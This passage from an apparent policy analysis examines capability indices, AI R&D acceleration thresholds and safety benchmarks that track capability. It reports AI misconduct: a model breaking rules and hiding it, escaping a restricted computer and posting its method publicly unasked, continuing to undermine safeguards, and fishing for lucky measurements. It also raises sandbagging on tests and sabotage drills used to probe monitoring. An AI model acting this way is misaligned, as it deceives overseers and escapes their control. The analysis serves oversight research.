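If the trend continues, it will reach about 170 on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date runs from 166.2 to 176.4. A developer predicting when models will cross a given level would therefore have to allow for several months of error even if the trend did not change.

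Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a trend of 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and the trend is about 13 ECI points a year.

To test how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks, they also dropped some benchmarks at random and refitted the model, repeating this 100 times. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year. The trend is therefore reliably upward, but the range is wide enough to affect a threshold. A developer that needs nine months of warning would allow for 7.7 points of growth at the low end and 11.4 at the high end.

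Other changes to the method mattered less. Using a different benchmark to set the scale barely changed the estimates, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-curve. But adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the trend to 0.42 units a year.

Developers may also train their models to do well on famous tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks for which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about 22% of the time, so it could easily be due to chance. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and would probably have missed a moderate amount of such training.

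All of these checks draw on the same pool of benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Dropping some of the benchmarks shows how the scores would change with fewer tests of this kind, but not how they would change if the pool included tests of laboratory work or deception.

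### The time horizon as another summary

METR's time horizon also reduces results on many tasks to one number, but it measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The tasks mostly involve software.

Suppose a model completes 95% of tasks that take people two minutes, 80% of those that take 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take eight hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take people, and the model might finish an hour-long task in three minutes. It also fails half of the hour-long tasks, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can rely on it for an hour's work.

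The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). The median for single benchmarks was 62%, among the 18 with enough data. The fitted relation is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

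where C is on Ho and colleagues' own scale. GPT-4, at 1.60, gets a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. This is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

Even an R² of 0.85 allows large errors on individual models. If the horizons in the sample typically differed from the average by a factor of five, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.9. The agreement is also less impressive because both measures rely partly on programming tasks.

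The time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI. A developer can imagine what an attacker might do with a model that completes week-long hacking tasks, and could set a threshold on that basis. It is much harder to say what an attacker could do with a model that scores 165 on the ECI. However, the ECI covers more kinds of task, and it takes little work to calculate because it uses existing results.

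Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the size of these intervals comes from the modelling assumptions. The objection is right, because one could stretch one end of the scale, reshape the S-curve to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. A straight line on the ECI is therefore poor evidence that the underlying ability is growing steadily, which makes it harder to treat faster growth as an alarm.

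### Is capability one quantity?

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability. They admit that this is false, but chose it as the simplest version to try first. Their predictions work rather well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores.

But much of the variation in these scores is between old models and new ones. Among children aged 4 to 16, height predicts vocabulary quite well because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds it predicts very little. Similarly, two skills that developers improved over the same years will be correlated across all models even if they have nothing else in common. A safety team usually wants to know how a new model differs from others released that year, and a single score is less reliable for that.

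Some of the differences between models of similar capability are linked to the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. On GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham (2025), who analysed essentially the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness". It distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

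*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and performance on older question-answering tests. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did.

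Some of that improvement probably comes from the human results added to the data. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both groups. The result is therefore stronger evidence of differences between AI models and people than of differences among AI models.

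There is also little reason to think that four is the right number of abilities. The data cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and that each new model in a family is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

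The four-ability model still lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. The Policy Lab's researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its skills at once. This is closer to an attack where every step must succeed, but the model did not converge. With so few scores, this failure doesn't show that real skills compensate for each other.

Trends over time are another reason to doubt that one number is enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the ECI, the time horizon and a separate mathematics index all rose faster once reasoning models arrived, but an index based on WeirdML did not. The first three lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models more easily. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year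 of earlier WeirdML data, so it may have missed a change. Even so, a faster rise in the ECI doesn't necessarily mean every skill is improving faster.

### Biology, cyber and deception

A general score can predict some kinds of dangerous knowledge. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 have ECI scores of 143, 150 and 159 in Epoch AI's September data, and they score about 35%, 41% and 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test. A logistic curve through the results for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5 predicts 42% for GPT-5, about one point above its actual score. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could reasonably use the ECI to guess a new model's virology score before testing it. The developer would not learn much about the real risk from this guess, because models with high virology scores gave novices no detectable advantage in the laboratory trial.

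The four-ability model has a similar limitation. Its estimate of scientific ability relies heavily on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. On the biology questions, the best model scores 87.5%, compared with 60.5% for human experts. Every model on this scale since 2023 scores above every human group. The Policy Lab's researchers attribute this mainly to breadth of recall. An alarm set at human-expert level would have gone off in 2023 and stayed on since.

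The general ECI is a poor guide to cyber risk because it includes almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* used an earlier set of about fifteen and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, which is turning a known software flaw into a working attack. An early version of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so a team that watched only the general ECI would have had no score for that version.

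Separate indices can't show whether cyber skill is growing faster than general capability over the long run. Epoch AI scales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Both indices would therefore show a 20-point gain between those models even if cyber skill had grown twice as fast as general capability. A sudden jump by one model would still be visible. But a developer that wanted to set a larger buffer for the faster-growing danger would need a measure with its own units, such as the number of steps a model completes in a simulated attack.

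The ECI is least useful for deception. None of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' study tests whether a model deceives its users. Deception is a tendency, and a more capable model might deceive people more skilfully but less often, so a higher score doesn't show whether the risk has risen or fallen. A single score for tendencies would probably work even worse, since a single factor fitted Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety results poorly.

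Deception could also distort the capability score. The method treats benchmark results as a measure of what a model can do, apart from random noise. If a model deliberately did badly on every test, its ECI would fall, and the interval around the score would not reveal the deception.

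## Using the speed of progress as an alarm

Developers can also use the ECI to measure how fast capability is rising. That speed affects every alarm described so far, because an alert threshold leaves too little time to respond if models improve faster than the developer assumed.

Faster progress is especially worrying if AI itself is causing it. AI models already do some of the work of AI research and development (R&D), such as writing code. If they speed that work up, better models arrive sooner, and those models may speed it up further. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. Capability would then pull further ahead of the safeguards.

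### What the developers' thresholds require

Anterola and colleagues compare the thresholds that three developers have set for this risk.

| Developer | Speed that crosses the threshold | Compared with | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Double | The rate expected without significant help from AI | Two years' progress in one | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
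| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new generation of model in one fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the speed-up |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated | The developer has used the model to speed up its work |

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation. At the threshold speed, that step might take only four weeks. A model would also cross Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

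Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Researchers who worked twice as fast wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because they would still need computing power to test their ideas.

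Progress at five times the usual speed for three months adds as much extra capability as progress at double speed for a year. If capability normally rises by 16 points a year, it would rise by 32 points in a year at double speed, 16 more than usual. At five times the usual speed, it would rise by 20 points in three months instead of 4, which is also 16 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds as equivalent if "several months" means three. They propose a common threshold, which a model crosses if it causes progress to run at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

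They present this common rule as a minimum that all three companies have in effect already accepted, but it is much looser than Anthropic's threshold. A developer that progressed at four times the usual speed for a year would gain 48 points more than usual, three times the extra progress in either example, without ever breaking the rule.

### The bend in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company checks for a change in the speed of progress. The company scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It keeps only the models that set a new company record and picks one of them as a breakpoint. It then fits one straight line to the records before the breakpoint and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would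 mean that the speed of progress had doubled.

The company tried three breakpoints and got ratios of 4.28, 2.00 and 1.86 between the slope after the break and the slope before it. The lowest ratio came from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The highest came from putting it at Claude Opus 4.6, where the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

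The highest ratio is the least reliable because the later line covers only the 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over such a short period, a one-point error in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year. Anterola and colleagues, who read the scores off Anthropic's graph, calculated a slope of 53.9 points a year for the same period. The difference between that slope and 67.4 corresponds to only about two points on the index.

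The estimate also depends on the release date. It would have been 36 points a year if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date a model becomes available inside the company, which developers don't always publish. One reason is that a developer could otherwise stay under a speed limit by delaying a release.

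Anthropic checked its result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and by refitting the index as it would have stood at each earlier release. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score especially uncertain. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but it isn't enough to establish whether the speed doubled.

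### Why Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Even a clear doubling in the speed of progress would not have been enough to cross the threshold, which also requires that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

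The most direct evidence comes from interviews, in which the people behind the advances that Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. If that is right, it explains the bend. But the company considers the details too sensitive to publish, which makes the most important evidence the hardest for outsiders to check, although external reviewers received more information. The interviews also can't account for gains whose source the company has not identified.

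Anthropic also points out that the slope reflects past progress. Researchers built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, so its score can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors. This is correct but only weakly reassuring, because the slope can't show that the effect will be small either. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, and the slope is of little use for predicting one.

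Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average (a geometric mean), as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argues that overall progress speeds up much less, because computing power also limits it. The company estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold.

A simple formula shows how much this depends on one assumption. Suppose that

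overall speed-up = (productivity gain)^k

where k measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain is needed for a doubling, k is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. If k were 0.4, the same fourfold gain would give 1.7, and at 0.5 it would give exactly 2. Anthropic didn't publish the value it used, and the fourfold figure is itself weak evidence. The company later described the survey as an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses. The estimate makes a doubling unlikely, but an outsider has no way to tell how unlikely.

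Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, since it focused on positive claims. Checking only those can correct exaggerations, but it can't find contributions that nobody noticed.

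Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's daily experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and gave these four arguments less weight. Its examples of the model's poor judgement include a session in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

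The conclusion was probably right, because a model with such basic faults is unlikely to have taken over research that depends on judgement. But the company admits that its reasons are hard to explain to outsiders. Although the alarm started with a calculation, the outcome depended on the opinion of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how its safety policy is applied.

### Applying the five-times rule

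Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule that leaves less room for judgement. They subtract the score of the company's previous best model from the new model's score and divide by the time between the two releases. If the previous best model is less than three months old, they use an older one. They then divide this rate of progress by a trend from a fixed earlier period.

Opus 4.6 was only two months old when Mythos Preview came out, so they compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5.

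| Comparison | Gain (points) | Days | Points per year | Ratio to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (under three months) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Mythos Preview is well below the limit of 5 on either comparison. Even if its score were wrong by 4 points in either direction, the main ratio would be between 2.0 and 3.3.

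The rule is less convincing as an alarm. To reach a ratio of 5, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 instead of 161. Anthropic would then have made 22 months of normal progress in less than four and a half months. A developer that needs six months to respond could see its models pass several other thresholds before this one. Anterola and colleagues call the rule conservative and offer it as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept. That is a reasonable aim for an agreement between competitors, but a company that wants early warning needs a lower threshold for its own use.

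The fixed period for the trend is worth keeping, whatever limit the developer chooses. Suppose progress gets 50% faster every year, from 16 points in the first year to 24, 36, 54 and then 81. A developer that always compares the latest year with the one before will get a ratio of 1.5 every time, even though progress in the fifth year is just over 5 times as fast as in the first.

### What the later models add

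If AI had started to accelerate research, the trend should have stayed steep after Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later. The company reported that Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the line through its earlier records, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months ahead of trend at the line's slope of 13.6 points a year.

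Opus 4.7 is poor evidence either way. It was released too soon to have gained much from Mythos Preview, and it belongs to a cheaper range of models. It also didn't set a new record, so it had no effect on the slope ratio. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8, which did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, according to its *System Card* (2026).

The scores published with Opus 4.8 also show how the scale can shift. R&D World reports 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.8 score is based on only 11 benchmarks. Mythos Preview's score was about 161 in April, but Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it updates the data. Anthropic considers such shifts well within the margin of error, but they are large for a measure of speed, since nearly 3 points is about two months of normal progress.

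Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is a better test because Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for months before Opus 5 was released. Anthropic scores it at 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. This is statistically indistinguishable from the 161.3 scored by Claude Mythos 5, the company's previous best model. At double the old speed, scores would have risen by about 9 points in the three and a half months after Mythos Preview. They rose by between 1 and 4 points, depending on which of the two figures for Mythos Preview one uses.

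This suggests a single jump followed by progress at roughly the old speed or slower, which would fit a one-off cause better than a feedback loop. Anthropic credits specific advances by its researchers, and the size of the model may have contributed. R&D World notes that Mythos Preview initially cost five times as much per token as the Opus models, which would make sense if it were much larger. But the uncertainty is nearly as large as the effect, and the index may be slow to register gains when few benchmarks are hard enough. Opus 5 was also the first Opus model to score above the old trend line. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as a further acceleration, though it calls the evidence inconclusive.

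### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

Progress can speed up because of more staff, more computing power or a good idea, as well as automation. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at these other inputs. For example, if the computing power used for training rose sharply just before capability did, it would be a more likely explanation than automation. They also suggest checking whether scores on tests of AI research have accelerated.

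They also argue that faster progress may call for stronger safety measures whatever its cause, because it brings other dangers closer. This is right for setting alert thresholds, but the cause matters more for predicting what comes next. A company can't repeat a one-off discovery at will, whereas a feedback loop could continue and grow stronger.

Attribution is a problem even when the trend looks normal, because a shortage of other inputs can hide AI's contribution. Anthropic says that if it detects no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing any, but this holds only if the other inputs are growing as usual. Suppose a shortage of computing power cuts the progress people would make without AI from 16 points a year to 8, and AI adds another 8. The total is still 16, so the slope ratio is 1 and no alarm goes off. Yet progress is double what it would have been without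 AI, which is what Anthropic's threshold describes.

### Measuring the automation directly

A developer could avoid much of this guesswork by measuring the share of research that AI does. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the extent of automation, its effect on the pace of progress, and people's ability to oversee it. The table lists eight of them and the main difficulty in using each.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
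|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could take over more of the work | Tests saturate, and miss long or ambiguous projects |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | High cost, and results depend on the people's skill |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | People or AI could be responsible |
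| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing the work to checking it | Tracking software intrudes on privacy |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Prices also affect it |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Whether errors get past the reviewers | Someone has to trace each piece of work |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | The developer can count only the attempts it detects |
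| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much the developer trusts AI to do alone | Permissions change and differ between teams |

Test scores are the earliest of these indicators, because a model has to be able to do research before people can hand research over to it. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked abilities it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on nearly all of the tasks, and in one it made a program run 399 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on that task with 40 hours of human work. The company can therefore no longer use the tests to show that a model is below the threshold, and it has stopped basing its decisions on them.

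Outside testers set the models a harder task, based on unpublished machine-learning research. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the research's five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement the four that Mythos Preview found. The model had little time for experiments, so it might have done better with more. But unlike much of real research, the task was well defined and success was easy to verify.

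Spending and working time show what a company has actually automated, but they change only after the automation has begun. They can also change for other reasons. If a developer spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff, computing is 60% of the total. If the price of computing then rises by half, its share becomes 69% with no change in who does the research. A developer could correct for this by counting the computing power it uses instead of what it pays. Chan and colleagues separately propose tracking how much of that power goes to each kind of research work.

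The oversight metrics address a different danger, that AI may do more of the research than people can check. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. They would be especially concerned if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased. The developer should therefore look at those two measures together rather than average them with the other metrics.

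They also suggest a drill in which the developer instructs a model to sabotage experiments and counts how many attempts its monitoring catches. This can reveal weak oversight before a real incident, though it doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Anthropic has begun to measure some of this by combining staff estimates of productivity with data on how much of its research uses AI. When it released Opus 5, it reported that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It publishes only part of the data, for competitive reasons.

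Anthropic also has an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This share is hard to convert into speed. If it measured researchers' time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everyone else worked as before, the research would take 74% as long and go about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the speed. The true effect could be larger if Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller if projects still have to wait for computing power.

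Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, which is another reason for caution. A model might overrate contributions from models like itself. A newer model might also rate the same project differently from an older one, so a fair comparison needs the same rater for both dates. People, preferably from outside Anthropic, could check a random sample of the ratings. Outside groups have already examined some of Anthropic's evidence. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, and both METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before release.

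Governments could collect the data that companies are reluctant to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting for measures such as subversion attempts and computing's share of spending, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Outside researchers could estimate a few other measures, including the number of research staff, from public sources.

One of their main recommendations for companies is to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capability research. In the first section's example, capability gained 15 points per checkpoint and the safeguards gained 5, so a margin of 20 points lasted for two checkpoints. If AI doubled the capability gain but left the safeguard gain unchanged, the margin would shrink by 25 points per checkpoint and would be gone before the next one.

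## When better safety scores do not mean a safer system

The margin between capability and safeguards can shrink while a developer's safety scores improve, even if every score is accurate. A safety test may mostly measure general capability, so a larger model does better on it without any work on safety. Use of a model may grow faster than its failure rate falls, so the total number of failures rises. And a test that finds no severe failures may have been too small to find them.

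### Safety tests that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. To find out which safety tests make this easy, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varies most between models, and took that sum as each model's capability score. It captured 71% of the variation in the results.

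Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

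| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating demographic groups alike | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to get past refusals | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
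| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify the morally right answer, and more capable models do this better. The sycophancy test measures how a model responds after a user states an opinion, and more capable models did worse on it.

Ren and colleagues warn against guessing the correlation from a benchmark's description, because even two ways of scoring the same property can give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference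 between confidence and outcome. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, and lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better despite its overconfidence. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

Later work has mostly supported the warning. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what models state under pressure with what they otherwise appear to believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation with honesty was −0.60). A developer that used accuracy to measure honesty would have wrongly reported that honesty improved with computing power.

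Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new models. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. The correlation with capability depends on which questions a developer reports. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 for questions whose text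 contains the answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' headline scores on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records they correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models scored.

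They also examined AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest of the 18 models, and it was one of the two weakest on graduate-level science questions. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed. If it tried and failed, a more capable model equally willing to do harm would rightly score as less safe, but the weak model's high score would not be evidence of good intentions or good training.

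### What a correlation can't settle

A safety test can correlate strongly with capability and still be useful, because capability sometimes causes safety. A model that knows more about drug interactions will probably give patients fewer dangerous answers, so scores on a test of such answers should rise with medical knowledge. The correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so Ren and colleagues would have safety researchers work on problems that won't shrink with capability.

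The 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, which can also exaggerate how closely two properties go together, just as children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Small samples add to the problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation between general knowledge and recognising harmless records was 0.85 for the first nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20 models.

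A weak correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero with everything. Two tests of the same safety property can also disagree for good reasons. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs of health that don't have to rise and fall together.

A better test of a safety score is whether it predicts harmful behaviour among models of similar capability. Wang and colleagues found that, after they adjusted for two knowledge tests, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence that AgentHarm captures that tendency, but it isn't evidence about safety in general. The study covered only 19 models, and the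 interval for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

A developer can make a similar adjustment for its own models. Suppose that its score on a safety test has so far risen by 2 points for every point on the ECI. If the next model gains 5 points on the ECI and 12 on the safety test, the developer should expect 10 of the 12 from capability alone, which leaves 2 to attribute to its safety work. The other 10 may still be useful to customers, but the developer can't infer that the model is safer overall, because its knowledge useful for weapons has probably increased too.

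### Fewer failures per task, more failures in total

Safety tests usually report only how often a model fails. The expected harm is the failure rate times the number of uses times the average harm per failure, as in the earlier estimate for cyberattacks.

Suppose a company replaces an autonomous model with a more reliable one. Because the new model is better, customers give it more tasks and access to more important systems.

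| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous tasks per month | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Failures per month | 100 | 300 |
| Average harm per failure | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $100,000 | $600,000 |

The new model fails a tenth as often per task, but it does thirty times as many tasks, so failures triple. Each failure also does twice as much damage, so the expected harm is six times as high. To keep the harm constant, the company would have had to cut the failure rate by a factor of 60.

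*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the first part of this calculation for language models by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in expected failures by a factor of ten. Severity is harder to measure and tends to rise with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 can't do.

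The old model would have done worse with the same work, failing 3,000 times a month if customers had given it all 3 million tasks. The failure rate matters to a customer choosing a model for a fixed amount of work, while the total number of failures matters to a government that has to deal with the damage or a developer that has to staff an incident team. If a developer publishes only the rate, nobody else can work out the total.

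Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that the model was its best-aligned release so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". (A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends.) In the same paragraph, it wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

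Both claims are hedged. The first covers only what Anthropic could measure, and "essentially" allows for exceptions, one of which external testers found. When they gave the model a record in which it had apparently already begun to undermine its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. The second claim is a judgement about risk, and Anthropic published no calculation for it.

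Anthropic explains how both can be true by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but whom clients hire for harder climbs in more dangerous places. Anthropic says the same applies to a capable model because it can do more harm when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people tend to give it more freedom and watch it less. These factors raise the harm per failure and the amount of risky use. They also make it less likely that someone will stop a failure in time, which the formula above includes only as part of the average harm.

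Growth in the number of customers can't be the main explanation, because Anthropic gave only selected partners access. But its own staff used the model widely and with less supervision than earlier models. During internal testing, early versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. A rate just below that would still produce almost ten cases per million interactions. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a restricted computer and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic reports that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6.

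Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the comparison with a mountain guide because climbers choose to go up the mountain. They think people who depend on AI are more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as the engine. They are right that the people at risk may not have chosen it, and this affects how much risk a company may reasonably impose. But total risk could still rise if the aircraft became safer per flight while flying many more people through worse weather.

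### What a clean test leaves open

The failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If a severe failure occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make this chance 5%:
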